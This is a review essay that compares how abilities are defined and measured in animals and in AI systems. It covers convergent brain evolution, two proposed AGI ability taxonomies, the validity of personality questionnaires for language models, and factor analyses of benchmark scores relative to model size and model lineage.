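When two distant lineages evolve the same ability independently, this convergence is evidence that similar problems favour the ability, and each origin counts as a separate observation. But it is weak evidence of how either animal does it. Suppose a crow and an ape both choose the right tool for a task. Both have a dorsal pallium, the part of the forebrain that became the cortex in mammals, but its wiring differs. In mammals, incoming sensory fibres form columns, while in birds and reptiles they run along the surface. The crow and the ape could therefore share the ancestral tissue and the ability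 without sharing the circuit that produces it. Researchers can still compare how often each animal chooses correctly, but they shouldn't assume that the two will make the same mistakes on a harder version of the task, or that training will help both in the same way.

Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, propose a stricter rule for when two species have the same capacity. The capacity must develop through the same mechanism in both, and that mechanism must be necessary for the capacity and have no substitute. They test the rule on human syntax and birdsong. Infants and young songbirds both need to hear adults early in life, and both practise (by babbling or by "subsong") before they master the skill. Some of the neurons that songbirds need for learning songs also resemble cell types in the mammalian cortex. Krickel and Goddu leave open whether syntax and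 birdsong meet the rule, but the case isn't promising, because most primates don't learn their calls this way, so the need for practice probably evolved separately in people and songbirds. The rule also requires knowing completely how a capacity develops in both species, and nobody knows that for syntax.

### In defence of functional categories

García, Salcedo-Gómez and Vázquez-del-Mercado (2024), in *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds*, defend the older practice of defining a capacity by what it does. For them, working memory is a system that stores and uses information in a certain way, whatever tissue it is made of. They accept that explaining the capacity will probably require some neuroscience, but they do not accept that it should be defined by neuroscience. They also want their categories to allow for capacities inherited from an ancestor in modified form, so defining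 capacities by function can still take evolution into account.

Some functional description seems unavoidable, because without one nobody could say that crows and apes had evolved the same ability by different means. Barton and Barrett rely on such a description themselves when they accept that behaviour converges. They note that octopuses solve problems flexibly although most of their neurons are in their arms, and that a severed arm goes on exploring. They object to the further assumption that an octopus and an ape think alike because they solve similar problems.

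That leaves less disagreement than the tone of the debate suggests. Coombs and Trestman (2025) argue in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* that vertebrates, arthropods and the group that includes octopuses separately evolved complex brains, along with a few traits for visually guided movement. They reject the charge that this ranks animals by their similarity to people. Their account makes sensing and moving central, as Barton and Barrett would wish, but it also treats complexity as comparable across all three groups.

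### How secure are the reconstructions?

Nobody can test animals that died 500 million years ago, so their abilities have to be inferred. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* sets out three conditions for claiming that an ability arose in the early members of a group. Diverse species in the group should have the ability and produce it with homologous brain mechanisms. Relatives outside the group should lack it or produce it differently. And it should have been useful to the animals that first had it. If the evidence fits several evolutionary histories equally well, the one with the fewest changes is preferred.

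The lamprey's forebrain shows how much can depend on that last rule. Part of it contains a map of the visual field, a map of the body and an area that controls movement, much like the cortex of mammals. Either this arrangement evolved once, in a common ancestor of lampreys and mammals, or it evolved twice. Cisek prefers a single origin, citing evidence from the wiring and neurotransmitters as well, but he grants that convergence is possible.

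A group may also gain an ability by putting an inherited structure to a new use, as the second of the three conditions allows. Showing that a structure is ancient therefore doesn't show that its present function is ancient, which matters because Cisek's categories are categories of function. The evidence for an ancient function is strong for the tectum, since stimulating it produces approach and avoidance in both lampreys and rodents. There is much less evidence that object recognition began as a way of selecting actions.

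### Testing the new categories

No study seems to have compared Cisek's whole set of categories with the textbook ones on the same data. Eickhoff (2020), in *Ontological Dimensions of Cognitive-Neural Mappings*, proposes judging a set of dimensions by how much of the variation in brain activity between tasks it explains. To apply this standard, researchers could label a large collection of imaging experiments once with textbook categories such as "attention" and "decision making" and once with Cisek's, then test which labels better predict the activity in held-out experiments.

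The comparison would not be entirely fair. Cisek built his categories to match brain structures, which gives them an advantage in predicting where activity occurs, while the experimenters designed most of the tasks with the old categories in mind. It would be more convincing if his categories also predicted behaviour. He expects the basal ganglia to choose between kinds of action and the cortex to choose between actions of the same kind, and he cites several studies that support the part about the cortex. If he is right, disabling the relevant part of the basal ganglia should impair an animal's choice between reaching and walking but not its choice between two fruits within reach, and disabling the reaching area of the cortex should do the opposite. If decision-making were a single ability, there would be no reason to expect this double dissociation.

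## Human ability lists and personality tests applied to AI

AI systems have no evolutionary lineage, so Cisek's method can't supply a list of their abilities. Researchers who want to score AI on several dimensions have mostly borrowed the dimensions from research on people. Two groups have each proposed a list of ten abilities for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks. The lists include many of the same abilities but divide them differently.

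### Ten components from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The model has three levels, with g at the top. The second level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned). The third contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction. Narrow abilities belong to the same broad ability if people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, beyond what g would predict.

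*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who also worked on the AGI definition. The AI version leaves out smell, touch and bodily movement, and splits McGrew's "long-term storage and retrieval" in two. Canivez and Youngstrom criticized the human model in 2019, arguing that many tests' scores for broad abilities add little once g is taken into account.

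Each component is worth 10% of the total:

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
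| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Newer models have overtaken both of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-5's profile looks a little like H.M.'s. The model had extensive knowledge from before a certain date and could repeat a short list, but it could not retain new information from one day to the next.

The low score for working memory is harder to interpret. GPT-5 got full marks for remembering text, but text is worth only 2 of the 10 points. The other 8 are for remembering sounds, pictures or combinations of them, and GPT-5 got 2 of those. Several of the speed tests also involve pictures or sound, which GPT-5 processed slowly. A model with better vision would therefore probably gain points for visual processing, working memory and speed at once. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the kind of input is a method shared by the tests of several traits, and someone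 who saw the three scores rise together might mistake this for a gain in general ability.

### Ten faculties from cognitive science

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), draws on experiments, brain imaging, patient studies and computer models as well as test scores. Eight of its ten faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several building blocks.

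The two lists put many of the same abilities in different places:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | a component of its own | part of memory |
| Reading and writing | one component | reading in perception, writing in generation |
| Mathematics | a component of its own | divided between reasoning and problem solving |
| Working memory | a component of its own | one of six executive functions |
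| Taking in and keeping new information | long-term memory storage | divided between learning and memory |
| Planning | part of reasoning | an executive function |
| Working out what others think | part of reasoning | part of social cognition |
| Producing speech | part of auditory processing | part of generation |
| Speed | a component of its own | outside the list, measured separately |
| Attention | no component | a faculty |
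| Metacognition | no component | a faculty |

The 2025 definition and the DeepMind paper also differ on which abilities count as human. The 2025 definition awards up to 3 of its 10 points for visual processing to generating images and short videos, while the DeepMind paper mentions image generation as something AI can do and people can't.

Some of these differences only concern where an ability is listed, since both groups would test planning. Others depend on questions that research on people has not settled. Burnell and colleagues list inhibitory control as a separate executive function and also put "perceptual inhibition" under attention, although inhibition no longer has its own factor in Miyake and Friedman's work. The 2025 definition has no entry for inhibition but includes the card-sorting test under reasoning, whereas in the Colorado study shifting predicted errors on that test. Neither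 group tested the boundaries between its categories on scores from AI systems, so the lists are hypotheses about AI even where the evidence from people is good.

### The case for a human list

Without a broad list of abilities, a developer can point to whatever its system happens to do well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list has an advantage because earlier theory fixed its structure in advance. Nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing the results, so a system can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset. But this argument covers only the list. Researchers still have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight them, and the human theory doesn't determine either choice.

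A list of human abilities also lets researchers compare AI with people. Burnell and colleagues, in the DeepMind proposal, plan this comparison more carefully than Hendrycks and colleagues, who let anyone grade the tasks by hand and accept that graders may reach different totals. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to take the same tests as the AI under the same conditions. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, but they show such profiles only for invented systems.

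This scale can be misleading because a system that only just passes the human median on all ten faculties has a more even profile than almost any person. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above every median matches the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but most people are below the median on at least one. If people's scores on the ten faculties were normally distributed and correlated at .39, the average among the Scottish tests, only about 6% of people would be above the median on all ten. If the scores were unrelated, the proportion would be 1 in 1,024.

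Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems will probably have processes people lack. They give the example of lidar, a sense that measures distance with laser light. Their taxonomy defines faculties by what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

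If the first caveat is right, a low score could result from the choice of abilities on the list rather than a weakness in the system. For example, attention matters to people partly because they can take in so little at once. A system with much more capacity might do badly on a test of selective attention and still do everything that people need selective attention for. Researchers can find out by checking whether the score predicts failures on other tasks. But a weakness in an ability that isn't on the list would never show up in the profile.

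A related problem is whether to let AI systems use tools during testing. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that hides poor memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history quiz then measures the ability to search, and they suggest giving the human sample the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory if everyone answers by searching.

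### What equal weights assume

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights assume that a point gained in mathematics is worth as much as a point gained in memory storage, and that a surplus in one can make up for a deficit in the other. Take two invented systems that have the same scores on the other eight components:

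| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Memory storage, out of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Points if each counts 10% | 11 | 10 |
| Points if mathematics counts 5% and storage 15% | 7.5 | 9 |

A is ahead of B with equal weights but behind with the second set. Someone who needs an assistant that remembers last week's instructions would have good reason to prefer those weights.

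The ranking can also change while all components remain equally weighted. Suppose a researcher decides that mathematics is a kind of knowledge and merges it with general knowledge. Each of the nine remaining components is then worth 11.1%, and mathematics, as half of one, is worth 5.6%. A gets 5.0 points for mathematics and 2.2 for storage, a total of 7.2, while B gets 3.3 and 4.4, a total of 7.8 (after rounding). B now ranks higher, although neither system has changed. The choice of boundaries between components therefore also determines how much each ability counts.

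Adding up the points also fits poorly with the 2025 definition's comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If that comparison is right, the lowest score should matter most, and B would be ahead from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall and have no long-term storage at all, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. The DeepMind proposal avoids the problem across faculties because it has no overall score. But it still combines many tasks into a single score for a faculty such as memory, which requires the same choice between adding up scores and giving the lowest one the most weight.

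### What followed the DeepMind proposal

The framework came with a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited people to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April and offered $200,000 in prizes.

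Turn Bench, a winning entry in the executive functions track, shows how hard it is to isolate a faculty. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners, describes its two sets of games. In one set, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, called this a critical mistake, and then wrote "I must finish what I started". In the other set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and the rules may later reverse. Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn, wasted turns rechecking worse ones, and committed to the good match only around turn 13, just as the rules reversed.

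zxsimon puts that last failure down to a combination of poor working memory and poor flexibility. It may be, but then a single score can't tell the two apart, and one would need other tasks that require only one of them. The human comparison was five people, who found the battle games trivial. zxsimon also doubts that the results carry over to practical use, because they may not be stable when the prompt changes, and finds it odd to credit language models with cognitive abilities at all.

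There is little evidence about the other winners. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on a no-code software site, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that a grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints that another winning entry was AI-generated. No study seems to have scored a real system on all ten faculties against the human sample the framework calls for.

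### Personality questionnaires as a test of invariance

Both lists depend on the assumption, called measurement invariance, that tests that work for people measure the same abilities in AI. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly with personality questionnaires. Most of these measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. People's answers reliably form these five groups, so researchers have a clear human pattern to compare with a language model's answers.

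A factor analysis needs many respondents, but a language model is in some ways only one. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) simulated many respondents by varying the prompt. They combined 50 short descriptions of a person with five ways of introducing each question and five ways of asking for the answer, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each completed two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. In the largest instruction-tuned model of Google's PaLM family, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at about .90, and more strongly than scores for different traits. In a PaLM model without instruction tuning, the same-trait scores hardly correlated. Trait scores from the better models also related to measures of aggression, mood and values much as they do in people. In the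 later journal version, which covers 18 models, the evidence of validity is again strongest for larger, instruction-tuned ones.

That is evidence of convergent and discriminant validity, but it has a weakness by Campbell and Fiske's standard because both measures are questionnaires with similar statements, and the same description of a person precedes both. A correlation of .90 shows that a model plays a described character consistently across the two questionnaires, but not that the items work in the model as they do in people.

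Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that models often agreed with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Questionnaires include such reversed statements to catch people who agree with everything. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 5 to both gets 5 for the first and, after reversal, 1 for the second. Its average of 3 doesn't measure extraversion, even though a moderately extraverted person who answers 3 to both gets the same average.

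Sühr and colleagues also used prompts to make models simulate different personalities, and the models' answers did not separate into the five factors found in people's answers. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) reached a similar result in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*. They used two validated questionnaires to compare the factors behind people's answers with those behind the answers of three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar constructs in the models, where those constructs might not exist at all.

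The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly analysed total scores for each trait, under prompts they had chosen, and claimed validity only for some models. Sühr and Peereboom and their colleagues analysed answers to single items, where a failure of invariance would show up. A total can be consistent even if its items aren't related to one another as they are in people. The item-level results matter more for comparing a model's extraversion with a person's, and they count against making that comparison.

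In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions a model saw at once. Models gave more flattering answers when they saw more questions, which make it more obvious that this is a personality test. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations, so its "personality" depended heavily on how many questions it saw together.

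Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. Instruction tuning and similar training made the scores more stable and the correlations between them more like those found in people, in line with Serapio-García's results. But the scores did not reliably predict what models did in behavioural tasks, and giving a model a persona changed its answers much more consistently than its behaviour. A similar worry about self-reports led zxsimon to consider inferring a model's confidence from the bets it makes instead of asking how confident it is.

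### What this means for ability tests

The failure on questionnaires does not carry over directly to tests of ability. A questionnaire item has no correct answer, so a model can get any score by agreeing a lot or sounding pleasant. Neither habit helps with a problem that has a correct answer, such as multiplying 9 by 10 by 11. A correct answer to a new problem shows that the system can solve that problem.

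A test of reasoning or memory designed for people may not measure the same ability in an AI system. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because they have to hold it in their heads. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so the same task may measure how well it can look something up. A perfect score therefore does not show that the model also has the abilities that go with a good digit span in people.

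The order of difficulty also seems to differ between people and AI models. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple prompts, one of which asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants of a question right across repeated attempts, those five averaged 85.6%. Occasional random slips would explain some of that drop, since 97% accuracy on each of four independent answers gives 89% for all four. But 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always count the objects in a picture, so a high mathematics score is good evidence of that ability in people,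 but weaker evidence in these models.

DeepMind deliberately looked for such weaknesses, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common they are. A fairer check would be to compare people and models with the same total score on a reasoning test and see whether they tend to get the same items wrong. If they don't, the totals are not comparable, even if every answer was scored accurately. The human samples that Burnell and colleagues propose to collect would make this check possible if they publish results for individual items as well as percentiles.

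## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

The lists of abilities from Hendrycks and from DeepMind both come from research on people. Researchers can also build a list by giving many AI models the same tests and looking at which scores go together. This approach reveals a stronger positive manifold than the one in people. Models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) tend to do well on nearly all of them. Researchers disagree about the cause, as they do about g in people, but for AI, model size is an obvious candidate.

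### Models in place of people

The analysis works as it does for people. Each row of a table is a model, each column is a benchmark, and the analyst correlates the columns. A high correlation between a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark means that models with good mathematics scores mostly have good reading scores too. It doesn't show that any model uses the same process for both.

Models differ from one another far more than people do. Those in one early sample had from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A comparable human sample would mix toddlers with adults, which would inflate the correlations between test scores.

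Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) seem to have published the first such analysis, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They took 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was .56, compared with .39 among the Scottish tests. They still settled on three factors instead of one: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, i.e. predicting the next word of ordinary text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The three factors fit the data poorly, scoring .70 on an index where psychologists usually want at least .90. A second, Bayesian analysis found much the same three groups, but it used the same 29 models, so it can't show that the groups would appear in others.

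Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested the Cattell-Horn-Carroll categories of human ability on a much larger set of language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results. Hendrycks and colleagues later took their ten components from these categories. According to the summary in Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the human categories didn't fit acceptably, but a factor model with a general factor and one narrower factor, for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, did. The general factor had an average loading of .81 and accounted for about 66% of the variance.

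A third group was more interested in forecasting than in the structure of ability. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at several sizes. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mostly programming.

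These results disagree less than "three factors" and "one factor" suggest. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlated with one another at .43, .51 and .22, so their data also show a general tendency. If 27 tasks all correlated at .56, the first component would explain 58% of the variance. As with the chimpanzees, part of the disagreement is about how to present the correlations.

### One factor in 156 models

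Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the exercise with newer models. They collected scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. This comparison is useful because a first factor always explains some variance, even in random data. Only one factor met this criterion. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above .76.

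They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, so they also adapted three tests used on people and gave them to ten models. One is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing cell of a pattern. Another is a search for tokens hidden in boxes, which requires keeping track of the boxes already opened. The third is the card-sorting test.

A model's average on these tests correlated .86 with its average on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as support for using their tests to predict general capability, and they also claim that the tests measure distinct abilities. Both can be true, but a correlation of .86 leaves only about a quarter of the variance in the tests' average for anything distinct. With ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about .50 to .97.

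Among the separate tests, scores on the matrices in picture form correlated only .09 with the general benchmark average, but .87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. This suggests a visual reasoning ability that most benchmarks miss, but the .87 comes from only six models, with an interval from about .20 to .99. Even with all ten models, a correlation of .09 would be compatible with a true value of .6. The other two tests barely converged with the benchmarks that should match them. Box search correlated .43 with a test of answering questions about long texts, and card sorting correlated .24 with a test of switching tasks. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

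GPT-5 scored .63 on box search when it saw only pictures and .99 when it also got a text description, although the text contained no new information. People did about equally well either way. This method effect also affects the AGI definition's working-memory score, and a single "box search" score would average over it. Eleven people took the same tests, which allows a rough check of whether people and models make mistakes in the same places. Much the same things were hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people, with rank correlations of .72 and .79, about as high as between two people. For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. So two models can have similar scores on the general factor and still have quite different weaknesses.

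### Does the factor measure size?

Bigger models do better at most tasks. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, scores on the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained over 90% of the variation. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns argues that the general factor is therefore largely a stand-in for size, and that earlier analysts mistook a design parameter for an ability.

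Partial correlation shows how this could happen. It estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models of the same size:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) ÷ √((1 − r₁ₛ²) × (1 − r₂ₛ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. Suppose the benchmarks correlate at .81 with each other and each correlates at .90 with size. The numerator is then .81 − .90 × .90 = 0, so among models of equal size, scores on one benchmark would not help predict scores on the other.

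Real benchmarks are very different from this. Kearns took 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and analysed their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles about things like dates, sarcasm and the order of shuffled objects. Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 after he removed the effect of size, which is still higher than the average among the Scots.

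A single general factor that is related to size but distinct from it would produce about that drop. In Kearns's simplest factor model, size explains 47% of the variance in the largest factor, so the two correlate at about .69. If every task has a loading of .8 on that factor, and size affects the tasks only through it, then two tasks correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, and each correlates with size at .8 × .69 = .55. The formula then gives a partial correlation of (.64 − .30) ÷ (1 − .30), or .48. The calculation is rough, since Kearns used rank correlations and the tasks vary, but it means his two averages are not evidence against a general factor.

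### Kearns's structured capabilities model

His main argument is a model that builds size in. Each of its five capabilities depends partly on the logarithm of a model's size, and each task score depends on the capabilities, plus an error of its own:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

task score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

Kearns calls this the structured capabilities model. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, it accounts for an AI model's size. Unlike Ruan and colleagues' components, it also accounts for error specific to one task, such as error caused by confusing instructions.

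He also transforms the scores, because a multiple-choice score can't go above 100% or stay far below the level of guessing:

transformed score = log((score − chance) ÷ (1 − score))

On a task with two options, chance is 50%, so a score of 75% becomes 0 and a score of 95% becomes 2.2. The transformation stretches the two ends of the scale, so going from 95% to 99% counts for about five times as much as going from 73% to 77%.

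In the plain factor model, with untransformed scores and no size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. But he also fitted a version with transformed scores and no size:

| Transformed scores | Without size | With size |
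|---|---|---|
| Shares of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| Fit index (1 is perfect) | .984 | .978 |
| Criterion that penalises extra parameters (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |

Transforming the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor, and then adding size to the model barely changed the factors. With or without size, the model let the five factors correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, like g in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

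In the last two rows of the table, including model size makes the absolute fit slightly worse and the penalised criterion clearly better. The fit is worse partly because the statistical model then also has to reproduce each task's correlation with size. The better criterion mostly reflects the undisputed fact that knowing an AI model's size helps to predict its scores, and it doesn't test whether a general ability exists.

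Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict performance on a new task. He hid one of the 19 tasks, estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how the capabilities relate to the hidden task. Then he predicted the top 20%'s scores on that task. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' components and 3.56 for model size alone.

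His model beat the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not significant. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. One task, working out when someone could have visited a place, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. So there's little reason yet to prefer his capabilities to the components for prediction. The comparison with size is stronger evidence, and it counts against his own thesis. Scores on other tasks predicted the score on the hidden task far better than size did, so they contain a lot of information that size doesn't.

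Kearns plausibly interprets the three larger factors in the structured model. He reads the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as semantic intuition and some reasoning, and the third as reasoning over several steps. But the factors could instead reflect task difficulty, since they begin to rise at successively larger model sizes. Tasks that are about equally hard tend to improve in the same models, and a factor analysis may group them for that reason alone. Kearns had no theory to test in advance, and he notes that all his tasks come from one benchmark in one format, which counts as a single method by Campbell and Fiske's standard.

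### If size causes a general ability

Even a partial correlation of zero would not prove that the general factor is unreal. In the example with correlations of .90 and .81, size might improve mathematics and reading separately, through unrelated changes in the network, or it might improve one general ability that both benchmarks use. If this ability depends entirely on size and each benchmark has a loading of .90 on it, the correlations would be the same in both cases. Holding size constant also holds the ability constant, so the ability can no longer contribute to differences in scores.

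Age in children works the same way. If vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate across children aged 6 to 12 but not among children of the same age, general ability doesn't explain why some eight-year-olds score higher than others, though it could still be what grows between 6 and 12.

The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of scale. Ruan and colleagues estimate the computation used in training as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens used as much computation as one with 14 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, but Kearns would treat the second as twice the size. With a better measure of scale, the average correlation might well fall below .48. But the more the measure also included data quality and training method, the closer it would come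 to covering everything that makes a model good, and controlling for all of that would remove any general ability too.

A better test is to keep the size fixed and change something else. Burnell and colleagues' sample contains a rough experiment of this kind. It includes four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and four InstructGPT models of the same sizes, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The differences between their factor scores, in standard deviations, are as follows (for the largest, davinci, they refer to the later of two InstructGPT versions):

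| GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| Babbage | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| Curie | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| Davinci (largest) | +0.52 | +0.34 | +3.60 |

The scores in the three columns don't rise and fall together, though they should if models differed only in a general ability. The three smaller models got much worse at predicting ordinary text and slightly better at comprehension, while the largest gained mainly in reasoning. This is decent evidence that a single number isn't enough to describe what training does. It's weaker evidence for a separate reasoning ability, because the small models' reasoning scores were already close to the lowest in the sample and had little room to fall. OpenAI may also have changed more than the instruction training between the two sets.

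Across all 29 models, instruction tuning correlated −.50 with language modelling and +.44 with reasoning. Burnell and colleagues infer that a change that improves one ability may harm another. In these four pairs, though, the small models got worse at language modelling and the large one got better at reasoning, but no model showed both effects to any real degree.

### Models with common ancestors

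Factor analysis assumes that each row of the table is an independent case, and AI models break this assumption as badly as related species do. Developers often start from the weights of an existing model and train it further. They also train different models on overlapping web text and use distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. A model can therefore inherit from several others at once, whereas animals can't inherit from distant species.

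Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics to trace these relationships. They treat the start of a text as a gene and the way a model continues it as the variant of that gene. They gave each model 128 openings, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared how often two models produced the same ones:

similarity = sum of (p × q) ÷ √(sum of p² × sum of q²)

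Here p and q are the proportions in which the two models give each continuation. If there is one opening with two continuations, a model that splits 75 to 25 between them and a model that splits 50 to 50 have a similarity of .50 ÷ √(.625 × .50), or about .89. The distance between two models is minus the logarithm of their similarity, and a standard algorithm builds a tree from all the distances.

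The tree had the right shape for five descendants of the Mistral model whose history is public. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped members of the same family together. But it measures resemblance, which can have causes other than descent. It placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models near one another, probably because their developers had each used a version of the same web archive.

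Yax and colleagues then predicted benchmark scores from these similarities alone. They left out one model family at a time and trained on the rest. Their predictions explained about 48% of the variance in the scores of the omitted family's models. So models that write similar text also tend to get similar scores, even on benchmarks unrelated to the openings.

This matters for the sample sizes. The leaderboard that Kearns used has 64 distinct architectures among its 4,576 models, and many entries are variants of a few popular ones. Statisticians have a simple formula for the number of independent cases that a clustered sample is worth:

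effective number = models ÷ (1 + (models per family − 1) × similarity within a family)

If Kearns's 4,395 models were spread evenly over 64 families, and scores within a family correlated at .8 (an invented figure), the sample would carry about as much information as 80 independent models. Ilić and Gignac partly accounted for this by removing near-duplicates, which cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. Kearns removed only models with missing results.

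In a small sample, one family of models can produce a whole factor. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the two largest InstructGPT models had reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11, while no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. They are the same size and were released ten months apart by the same developer, so they are close to being one case. The smallest InstructGPT model accounts for 56% of the variance in the language modelling scores. The three factors may be real, but in this sample two of them depend heavily on what OpenAI did to a handful of models.

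The general factor is less vulnerable to this objection. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component rose with training computation within one model family after another, including families trained mainly on program code. Differences between developers can't explain a rise within a family, though they could produce a general factor if developers with good data and large budgets made models that scored higher on everything, just as species averages can correlate when individuals' scores don't. However, the rise within families can't separate general ability from scale, because models in a family differ in little else. Separating them would require comparing models from different families trained with the same amount of computation, to see whether families that are better at mathematics are usually also better at reading.

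### What a single number leaves out

A strong general factor is the best argument for ranking models with one overall index. If ten benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, their average is more reliable than any single score and predicts the individual scores fairly well. In Haznitrama and colleagues' data, a model's position on the factor would explain about 75% of the variance in a typical benchmark.

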